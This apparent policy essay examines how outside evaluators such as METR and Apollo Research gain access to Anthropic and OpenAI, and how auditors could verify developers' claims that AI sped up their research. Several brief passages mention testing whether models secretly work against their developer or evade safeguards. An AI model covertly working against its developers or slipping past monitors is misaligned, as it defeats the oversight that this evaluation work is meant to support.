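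Money is less of a concern, since METR says on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no compensation for risk assessments, although companies have provided access and free use of their models. But a reviewer can depend on access as much as on fees. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

If METR had refused weak terms, there would probably have been no outside review. METR found a miscounted answer at Anthropic and missing data at OpenAI, which the public might not have learned about otherwise. Accepting weak terms is easier to defend if it leads to better ones, but the evidence for that is mixed. Anthropic could veto the report on its review, even though METR had already begun a four-company pilot in which no company had that power. Anthropic gave METR much better terms in October, but by then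 the Hugging Face attack had put developers under heavy political pressure. OpenAI had been through the same attack, and in November it gave METR a narrower scope than METR had proposed.

### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the pace of AI development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Both companies spoke of giving evaluators access like an employee's. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

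Neither promise created anything like sworn status, and the companies could still choose their evaluators. At the end of September, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that listed independent evaluation among four safety measures without specifying how to carry it out.

More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter calling for evaluators to have, at a minimum, control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that in each evaluation, the evaluator try to verify or disprove specific safety claims the developer has made. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, designed this approach for the risk that a model secretly works against its developer. It would suit claims about research speed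 at least as well, because a claim such as "Claude led 26% of our research in August" is more precise than most safety claims.

The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. The open letter says that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic, but its staff who sell Claude to clients would be unlikely to welcome a damning report from their colleagues.

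### The dispute over publication

Reuters reported in October that the terms offered in private negotiations were less generous than the public promises. Two people familiar with the talks said that, as recently as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic had softened its position in talks with some evaluators.

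Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said reviewers who had worked with it before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new reviewers until they had learned how its models operate and built a working relationship with it. OpenAI said it would redact confidential information but wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions.

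The unnamed sources told Reuters that the companies took this position because evaluators might take secrets to a rival, which is a plausible concern. But a fact that reveals a training method may also be the best evidence that the method is dangerous. A contract seen by Reuters lets a company withhold consent to publishing any confidential information. A company that enforced such a clause strictly could keep most of an evaluator's evidence out of the report without formally vetoing it.

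The parties also discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work. Statistical agencies supervise their researchers too, but employees of the firms whose returns are being studied aren't in the room. If a developer's employee can see which files an auditor opens, the auditor can't follow a suspicion without revealing it, and staff may not want to talk to her. The custodian could instead log the files she opens and show the log to the company only if a leak occurred.

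Another proposal would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This addresses a real risk, but very few people have the right skills, and METR works with several developers. Applying the rule to individuals seems reasonable, but extending it to whole organisations would leave developers with fewer evaluators to choose from and prevent any evaluator from comparing two companies.

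### What Anthropic has given METR

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

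Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material. These terms are much better than those of the spring review, because a company that redacts too much now risks a public complaint from a reviewer who has read the original.

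Some of the team's obligations resemble those in a research data centre. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the six evaluators work under binding agreements, and even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. Companies use similar clean teams to keep sensitive information separate. Clubic also reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague, which no statistical agency could arrange for an economist.

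Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The main flaw is that a bank can't send its examiners away, while Anthropic can presumably end its agreement with METR.

Anthropic gives outside evaluators one of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. METR is in the top tier, which has similar publication rights and access like an employee's. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and better publication rights afterwards.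 Starting in the lowest tier gives a new evaluator time to show that it can keep secrets, but also a reason to avoid displeasing the company during its first review.

None of the published exclusions would obviously stop METR from checking Anthropic's 26% figure. METR's team could compare the ratings with the Slack messages and documents behind them, and the researchers who did the work are in the same building. In November, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) mentioned a recent report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up model development significantly, which had alarmed some people in the field.

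Access to staff also allows a check that no data room can offer. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose that auditors pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI, much like an oral examination. They point out that the people who supervise a task that Claude "leads" don't have to understand the work. An embedded evaluator could test supervisors this way on a sample of such tasks. If they couldn't explain the work, readers would know that their supervision means less than it appears to.

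### What OpenAI has agreed to

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four assessors who have different tasks. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's promise of "deep access" to some of the resources its researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
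|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Approved staff contacts, and limits on publishing what staff say |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, with a second assessment not yet settled |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
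| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme breaks Altman's promise. The engagements are short, no assessor can read the company's Slack, and none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told a radio station that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

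Existing proposals for standards give some idea of what is missing. Bodkin and colleagues explain that one voluntary standard for outside evaluators requires access to AI systems, data and documentation but not to the development process or the people involved. A stricter proposal has four levels of assurance and, from the second level up, calls for engagements of at least several months and interviews with staff. OpenAI's August investigation was far too short to meet the length requirement. Apollo's team of six will be at the company for four months, which is long enough, but the rules on interviews are restrictive.

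If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. They can ask the company to approve more people. Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule can stop a mistaken remark from becoming a published finding, but it also gives the company a say over whether unfavorable statements are published. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can still report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

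Employees may be reluctant to speak anyway. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's August report, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration. All three criticised the new programme. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, other employees might reasonably conclude that talking to an assessor could get them fired.

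Apollo's terms for redactions are better than METR's. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them, which is more informative than METR's general statement that nothing important is missing.

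None of the four assessments covers research speed. If OpenAI added one that did, on the same terms, the rules on staff contacts would matter a lot. Suppose a researcher wanted to tell the assessors that her team had begun splitting up long tasks to raise the published success rates of OpenAI's agents. If she wasn't on the approved list, OpenAI would learn of the contact before she could explain her concern. The assessors could then publish her claim only if OpenAI confirmed it or they found the same pattern in the task logs, so they would need access to the logs from the start.

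## Who holds the data and who vouches for it

Access to a developer's logs won't help an auditor much if the logs are wrong. A research data centre controls who sees the records and what leaves the building, but these controls don't make the records accurate. The economist studying robots can put some trust in the Census Bureau's files because Bureau staff wrote the questions, set the definitions, had the legal power to demand answers and corrected many of the mistakes. An AI developer decides for itself what to log, how long to keep it and what counts as a speed-up. An auditor who copied only the data centre's controls would get secure access to whatever the developer had chosen to record.

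### How an agency checks what firms report

The official statistics closest to research-speed data come from the Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey (BERD), which NCSES sponsors jointly with the Census Bureau. It and its predecessors have measured American companies' research spending since 1953. For 2023, the Bureau sampled 46,000 companies and collected data on more than 500 variables, such as research staff, salaries and the type of work. The law required the companies to answer and the Bureau to keep their answers confidential.

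Bureau staff run several hundred automated checks on the returns. About two-thirds of these look for arithmetic errors and contradictions, such as costs that don't add up to the stated total. The others flag unusual values for an analyst to examine. If a value looks wrong or is missing, staff can contact the company. If that fails, they fill the gap with an estimate, which statisticians call imputation.

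Some errors are visible only to people who know the industry. Several companies reported little or no research, although the survey's experts expected a lot. Some of them had done research under contract for customers and recorded it as a cost of sales. Analysts asked the largest of these companies to resubmit their returns. AI developers could easily make the same mistake. If a team builds custom models for clients, the company may file the team's experiments under customer work and leave them out of the research log. To notice the gap, an auditor would have to know roughly how many experiments such a team runs.

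The results are imperfect even with legal powers and hundreds of checks. In 2023, 29% of the sampled companies gave no usable response. Most large companies did respond, and among companies already known to do research, NCSES put the response rate, weighted by company size, at 94%. But only 70% of the final estimate of research performed in the United States came from reported figures or data of similar quality. The rest came from imputation and from giving extra weight to companies that had responded.

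A more worrying problem for an auditor came to light in the same year, when some companies stopped reporting spending that had never met the survey's definition of research. This meaningfully reduced the national figure, and NCSES didn't revise the figures for earlier years. These companies had presumably overstated their research for some time without failing the automated checks, because a company that makes the same mistake every year looks consistent. The Census Bureau and NCSES's draft *Survey Operations Plan for the Annual Business Survey (ABS) Reference Year 2025* (2026) adds that some respondents answer the same question differently each year, and that different parts of one organisation may interpret it differently.

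Companies still disagree about what counts as research after seventy years of surveys, so AI developers will surely disagree about what counts as a speed-up. With an official definition, someone can eventually find the error and correct it, but nobody can say which developer is wrong if each uses its own.

### What the surveys ask about AI

BERD ended as a separate survey after the 2024 survey year, and its questions moved into the Annual Business Survey, which goes to about 230,000 businesses and nonprofits. The survey's coverage rules would include any large for-profit AI developer in the United States, and the Census Bureau always includes companies it knows do a great deal of research. The Bureau's disclosure rules prevent it from confirming that OpenAI or Anthropic is in the sample.

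Companies report in the surveys how much they spend on AI research. NCSES's *Companies with domestic R&D paid for by the company and others* puts the 2022 total at $37.0 billion across 3,960 companies. A flag beside this official figure means that more than half of it came from imputation and reweighting, which estimate what companies would have reported if they had answered.

Other questions concern the use of AI. NCSES's *Artificial Intelligence in the Business Sector* reports that in the Annual Business Survey for 2021, 27% of the companies that used AI said it had raised their workers' skills and 55% said it had made no difference. The Census Bureau also runs a much quicker survey every two weeks. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of businesses were using AI from December 2025 to early May 2026.

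None of these figures measures how much AI speeds up research. A developer would report billions of dollars of AI research even if its staff wrote every line of code by hand, and it would count as only one business that uses AI even if its agents did nearly all the work. The surveys don't yet collect data on research speed, but they could supply a model for doing so.

### Three possible custodians

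An audit could leave the records with the developer, have a statistical agency collect them, or give control of them to an independent body. The table compares these options, assuming the agency works under its present laws.

| | Developer's own secure room | Statistical agency | Independent body with a clean team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of the data | The company selects and prepares the records | Common definitions and compulsory answers, but companies fill in the forms | Auditors can compare raw records, if the company must supply them |
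| Security | No new copies of the records | Strong legal protection, but rivals' secrets end up in one place | Good if the records stay at the developer |
| Speed | Days or weeks | More than a year for a new annual question | Months at first, perhaps weeks later |
| Expertise | The best, but the company employs it | Strong in statistics, weaker in machine learning | Can recruit both kinds of expert from a small pool |
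| Freedom to publish | As much as the contract allows | Totals only, with no company named | Can name the company if a law or contract permits it |

The developer's own room is the easiest to set up, and OpenAI's August visitors worked in something like it. Its weakness is that the company prepares the data. An internal audit department could help by certifying that the files are complete before an outsider arrives. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes auditors who report directly to the company's board and can in principle see everything. The company can employ them all, hire an outside firm, or combine an internal head of audit with external specialists. Keeping the work in-house exposes fewer secrets but gives outsiders more reason to doubt the auditors' independence. A board about to raise money may also like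 an impressive speed-up as much as the managers do, so an outsider should repeat part of the internal auditors' work.

A statistical agency would give every developer the same form and definitions. Statistical agencies are also good at getting answers from large companies. The Census Bureau assigns account managers to about 500 of the biggest research spenders, and in its draft plan it describes this programme as very successful.

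But the agency would be slow. The Bureau first invited public comments on the newly merged Annual Business Survey in September 2025. It planned to send the survey out in May 2026 and accept answers until the end of December, 16 months after the first notice. The fortnightly survey returns results much faster, but adding questions still takes time. The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* reports that the Office of Management and Budget approved a set of AI questions in May 2025 on the condition that the Bureau test them on respondents and then submit the final wording. Outsiders can only ask for new questions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* urged the Bureau to add AI spending to another business survey, from which the Bureau planned to remove details on software.

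The independent body would borrow its method from company mergers. Competitors discussing a merger can't simply show each other their prices and customer lists, because the deal may fall through. Instead, they let a "clean team" study both companies' data in a controlled "clean room" and keep its members out of decisions where they could misuse what they learned. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such teams at AI developers and having auditors work where the company can't watch or influence their tests.

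Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, and the second would suit most questions about research speed. Auditors at that level work for months, see samples of logs and records of how the company divides its computing power, and interview staff. They should be able to catch carelessness and hand-picked results, but they assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that such an audit would cost $1 million or more. Ruling out deliberate deception would take the fourth level, which they consider infeasible today.

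Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI developers or hope to, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits. They designed the scheme for four kinds of risk, including misuse and model theft, but not for research speed. The methods should still transfer, because checking a claim about speed requires many of the same logs and interviews as checking a claim about safety.

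A body that stored several developers' raw logs would be an attractive target for thieves, so the logs should stay on each developer's premises while the independent body controls the auditors' accounts, their software and the output review. Each developer could also send the body a daily hash of each log, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If someone later edited the log, it would no longer match the hash the body had received. The hash reveals nothing useful about the log's contents, but it can't show that the original entries were true.

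### An invented request

Suppose a developer announces that the median time from proposing an experiment to getting a result fell from 10 days to 7 between the first and third quarters of a year, and credits AI. To check whether the time fell and whether AI was the cause, an auditor would need records from both quarters.

| Record | What it tells her | What she can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
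| Experiment proposals | When the clock starts | The first messages and code on the same idea |
| Scheduler logs, which show when each job waited and ran | Queueing and running time | Bills for cloud computing or electricity |
| Notes on results | When the clock stops | The decision that used the result |
| Logs of AI agents | Which parts AI did | The company's internal spending on AI use |
| Staff list | Who could have run experiments | Payroll |

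Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems leave extensive logs, which make their work easier to audit than a person's. The hardest part to reconstruct is therefore the work people did before they wrote anything down. If researchers used to file a proposal as soon as they had an idea, but now spend two days developing it with an AI first, an experiment's recorded time will fall by two days even though the real time may not have changed. The auditor should ask a random sample of researchers when they began working on their latest experiments, and look in their messages for evidence of those start dates.

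Next she has to check for missing experiments. Suppose the third-quarter log contains 1,000 experiments that used 6 million processor-hours, but the scheduler shows 7.5 million charged to experiments. At the logged average of 6,000 processor-hours each, the missing 1.5 million would be enough for 250 more experiments.

Those 250 missing experiments could change the result considerably. The median of all 1,250 experiments is roughly the 625th shortest. That is the 625th shortest in the log if every missing experiment was slow, and the 375th shortest in the log if every missing experiment was quick. If those two logged experiments took 9 days and 5.5 days, the true median could be anywhere between 5.5 and 9 days, so the fall from 10 days might be only a third as large as the company claimed.

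To narrow this range, the auditor draws a random sample of the unexplained jobs and asks the people who ran them what the jobs were. She learns that most belonged to one large training run that someone had charged to the wrong account. She traces the rest and finds 30 experiments that researchers had abandoned. Because these never produced a result, she counts all 30 as slow. The median is now the 515th shortest time of 1,030, still about 7 days. After making the same checks on the first quarter, she can confirm that the median fell from 10 days to 7.

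She should also check whether researchers started recording one large experiment as several small ones. If they did, the scheduler would show a sudden rise in small, closely related jobs.

### More processors or better AI?

The auditor then finds that the number of processors available for experiments grew by 60% between the two quarters. The number of experiments hardly changed, so each could use more computing power. She breaks down a typical 10-day experiment from the first quarter:

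- 2 days to design the experiment and write the code
- 3 days waiting for processors
- 4 days running
- 1 day to analyse the results

Waiting and running together took 7 days. If both shrank in proportion to the extra processors, they would take 7/1.6, or about 4.4 days. With the 3 days of human work unchanged, the experiment would take 7.4 days, so the new processors could explain 2.6 of the 3 days saved. But if AI had done all the human work instantly and nothing else had changed, the experiment would have taken exactly 7 days, so the total alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

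Timings for each stage help. Suppose that in the third quarter human work fell by one day to 2 days, and machine time (waiting and running) fell by two days to 5. Crediting AI with a third of the improvement and the new processors with the rest could understate or overstate AI's contribution. AI agents may have rewritten the code so that it ran faster, in which case AI deserves some credit for the machine time. Or they may have filled the queue with their own jobs and made everyone wait longer. Extra processors can also save human time, because researchers don't have to spend as long making their code efficient.

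The auditor could look for teams that received no new processors. If their experiments also took three days less, the processors probably weren't the main cause. But managers may have given the processors to the teams with the most urgent work or the best ideas, so the two groups could differ in other ways. More records would let her adjust for some of these differences, but she could never be sure she had found them all.

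The best evidence would come from a trial. For a few weeks, the company would randomly choose some experiments for researchers to run without AI, and compare how long they take with the others. The number of experiments needed depends on how much their durations vary. If about two-thirds of them take between 0.45 and 2.2 times the typical duration, a trial with 80 experiments in each group would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a 30% reduction in time. Detecting a 10% reduction would take about 900 in each group, nearly as many as the whole company runs in a quarter.

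Even a good trial might not explain the fall from 10 days to 7. The researchers already had some AI tools in the first quarter, so a comparison with no AI at all would measure everything AI contributes, including time it was already saving before the fall. To explain the fall, the company would have to compare its current AI tools with those it used in the first quarter, which is possible only if it has kept the old models and the software around them.

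A trial also slows the developer's research. If AI saves three days per experiment, 80 experiments without it would take a combined 240 days longer, though many would run at the same time. Access to existing records doesn't give an auditor the right to impose that delay, so either someone must have the power to order a trial or the company must agree to one.

### What each custodian could report

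In the developer's own room, the auditor might get the experiment log within days. If the developer refused to show her the scheduler, she could report only that the log the developer supplied showed a fall from 10 days to 7. Readers would probably remember the numbers and overlook the qualification.

A statistical agency could ask every developer for its median time, its processor use and the share of experiments that involved AI. Its staff could question a return whose processor-hours didn't add up. More than a year later, the agency might publish an industry average, but the statistical-purpose rule would stop it from telling the public whether this company's claim was true. The agency would also have trouble identifying the cause, because a yearly form can't show what happened inside each experiment.

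The independent body could do the work described above if it could get the raw logs. It could confirm the fall, report that the processors might explain most of it, and say that AI's share would remain unknown until someone ran a trial. This is the most useful of the three answers, even though it leaves the company's main claim unproven.

The independent body also needs a rule for when a company refuses access. Brundage and colleagues say that if a company withholds access without adequate justification, auditors should draw an adverse inference, as they do in financial auditing. Suppose the company in the invented case disclosed the 7.5 million total but wouldn't let anyone examine the jobs behind it. The auditor could treat all 250 missing experiments as slow and publish a median of 9 days, with an explanation, which would give the company a good reason to produce the jobs. The auditor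 shouldn't do this when the company has a legitimate reason to refuse and offers another way to check, so both sides would need a quick way to settle disputes.

The results would go into two documents.

| Public report | Confidential annex |
|---|---|
| Medians of 10 and 7 days, with dates and definitions | Time spent in each stage |
| A statement on how complete the records were | Processor totals and the list of unexplained jobs |
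| A statement that extra processors could explain most of the fall | The 60% growth figure and the full calculation |
| A statement that the records don't establish AI's contribution | Comparisons between teams and a plan for a trial |
| The number of redactions and refused requests | The material concerned and the company's reasons |

Rivals would learn that the company had added processors, but not how many. They couldn't calculate the growth from the published medians, because they wouldn't know how much of each experiment's time was spent waiting and how much running. The public report still has to mention the processors. Giving only the two medians would protect the company's secret a little better, but it would leave readers thinking that an auditor had confirmed the effect of AI.

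Brundage and colleagues propose sending full reports to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. A second auditor should also be able to read the annex and repeat the calculations, much as Census Bureau staff can with an economist's technical report. Readers could not tell from the published total that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in its staff survey as a no.

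### Laws that could supply the missing powers

The US government may not need a new law to collect industry statistics on research speed. Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) confirms that businesses in the sample must answer the Annual Business Survey, and that the agencies running it can rotate topics on and off. The agencies could propose questions on experiment times and computing use, subject to the budget office's approval. However, the resulting statistics would still provide no way to check a named company's claim.

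Laws aimed at AI don't clearly fill that gap. Goyal and colleagues write that New York City, California and the EU have recently passed laws that require audits or related assessments. But an audit duty covers only its own subject. A right to test a product for bias, for example, wouldn't give auditors access to the developer's experiment logs. Exaggerating a speed-up also falls outside the narrow set of incidents that SB 53, California's frontier AI law, requires developers to report.

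Brundage and colleagues say their four categories of risk largely match those in the EU's AI Act, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. An auditor of research speed therefore shouldn't assume that any of these laws gives her access. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must make their board or a similar body responsible for assurance about how they manage serious risks. That could encourage them to set up internal audit departments, but it doesn't by itself give outsiders a right to the records.

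Some bills in Congress would require audits of frontier AI companies, though they were still proposals when Goyal and colleagues wrote about them in late November 2026. Whether such a bill would help with auditing research speed depends on its details. Requiring a company to hire an auditor achieves little if the company can choose which records to show her. A public register of approved auditors could exclude people with conflicts of interest or too little expertise, but a registered auditor would still need a right to see the scheduler logs.

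The invented request suggests what to look for in a bill. The developer would have to use common definitions, keep its raw logs for a fixed period and hand them over when asked. The auditor would need the right to question staff, publish a verdict on the named company and report refusals. Legislators will probably be most reluctant to let anyone order a trial, because a trial interferes directly with a company's research. They could start by requiring one only when a company publicly claims that AI caused a specific speed-up. The company could avoid the trial by withdrawing the causal claim and publishing only the change in time taken.

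Someone would also have to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit companies listed on US stock exchanges. Its standards would need government approval, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. At the higher levels of assurance, they also want someone other than the audited company to fund the audit. One way to do this would be a levy on all developers, which would prevent a company from reducing its auditor's income by complaining about a report.

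The duty to keep records should take effect before the rest of such a law. An auditor who gains access in 2028 could work out how long experiments took in 2026, and repeat some of them with 2026 AI tools, but only if the developer has kept the logs and the old models. Developers could agree by contract now to keep both, and storing the logs would cost very little compared with running the experiments.
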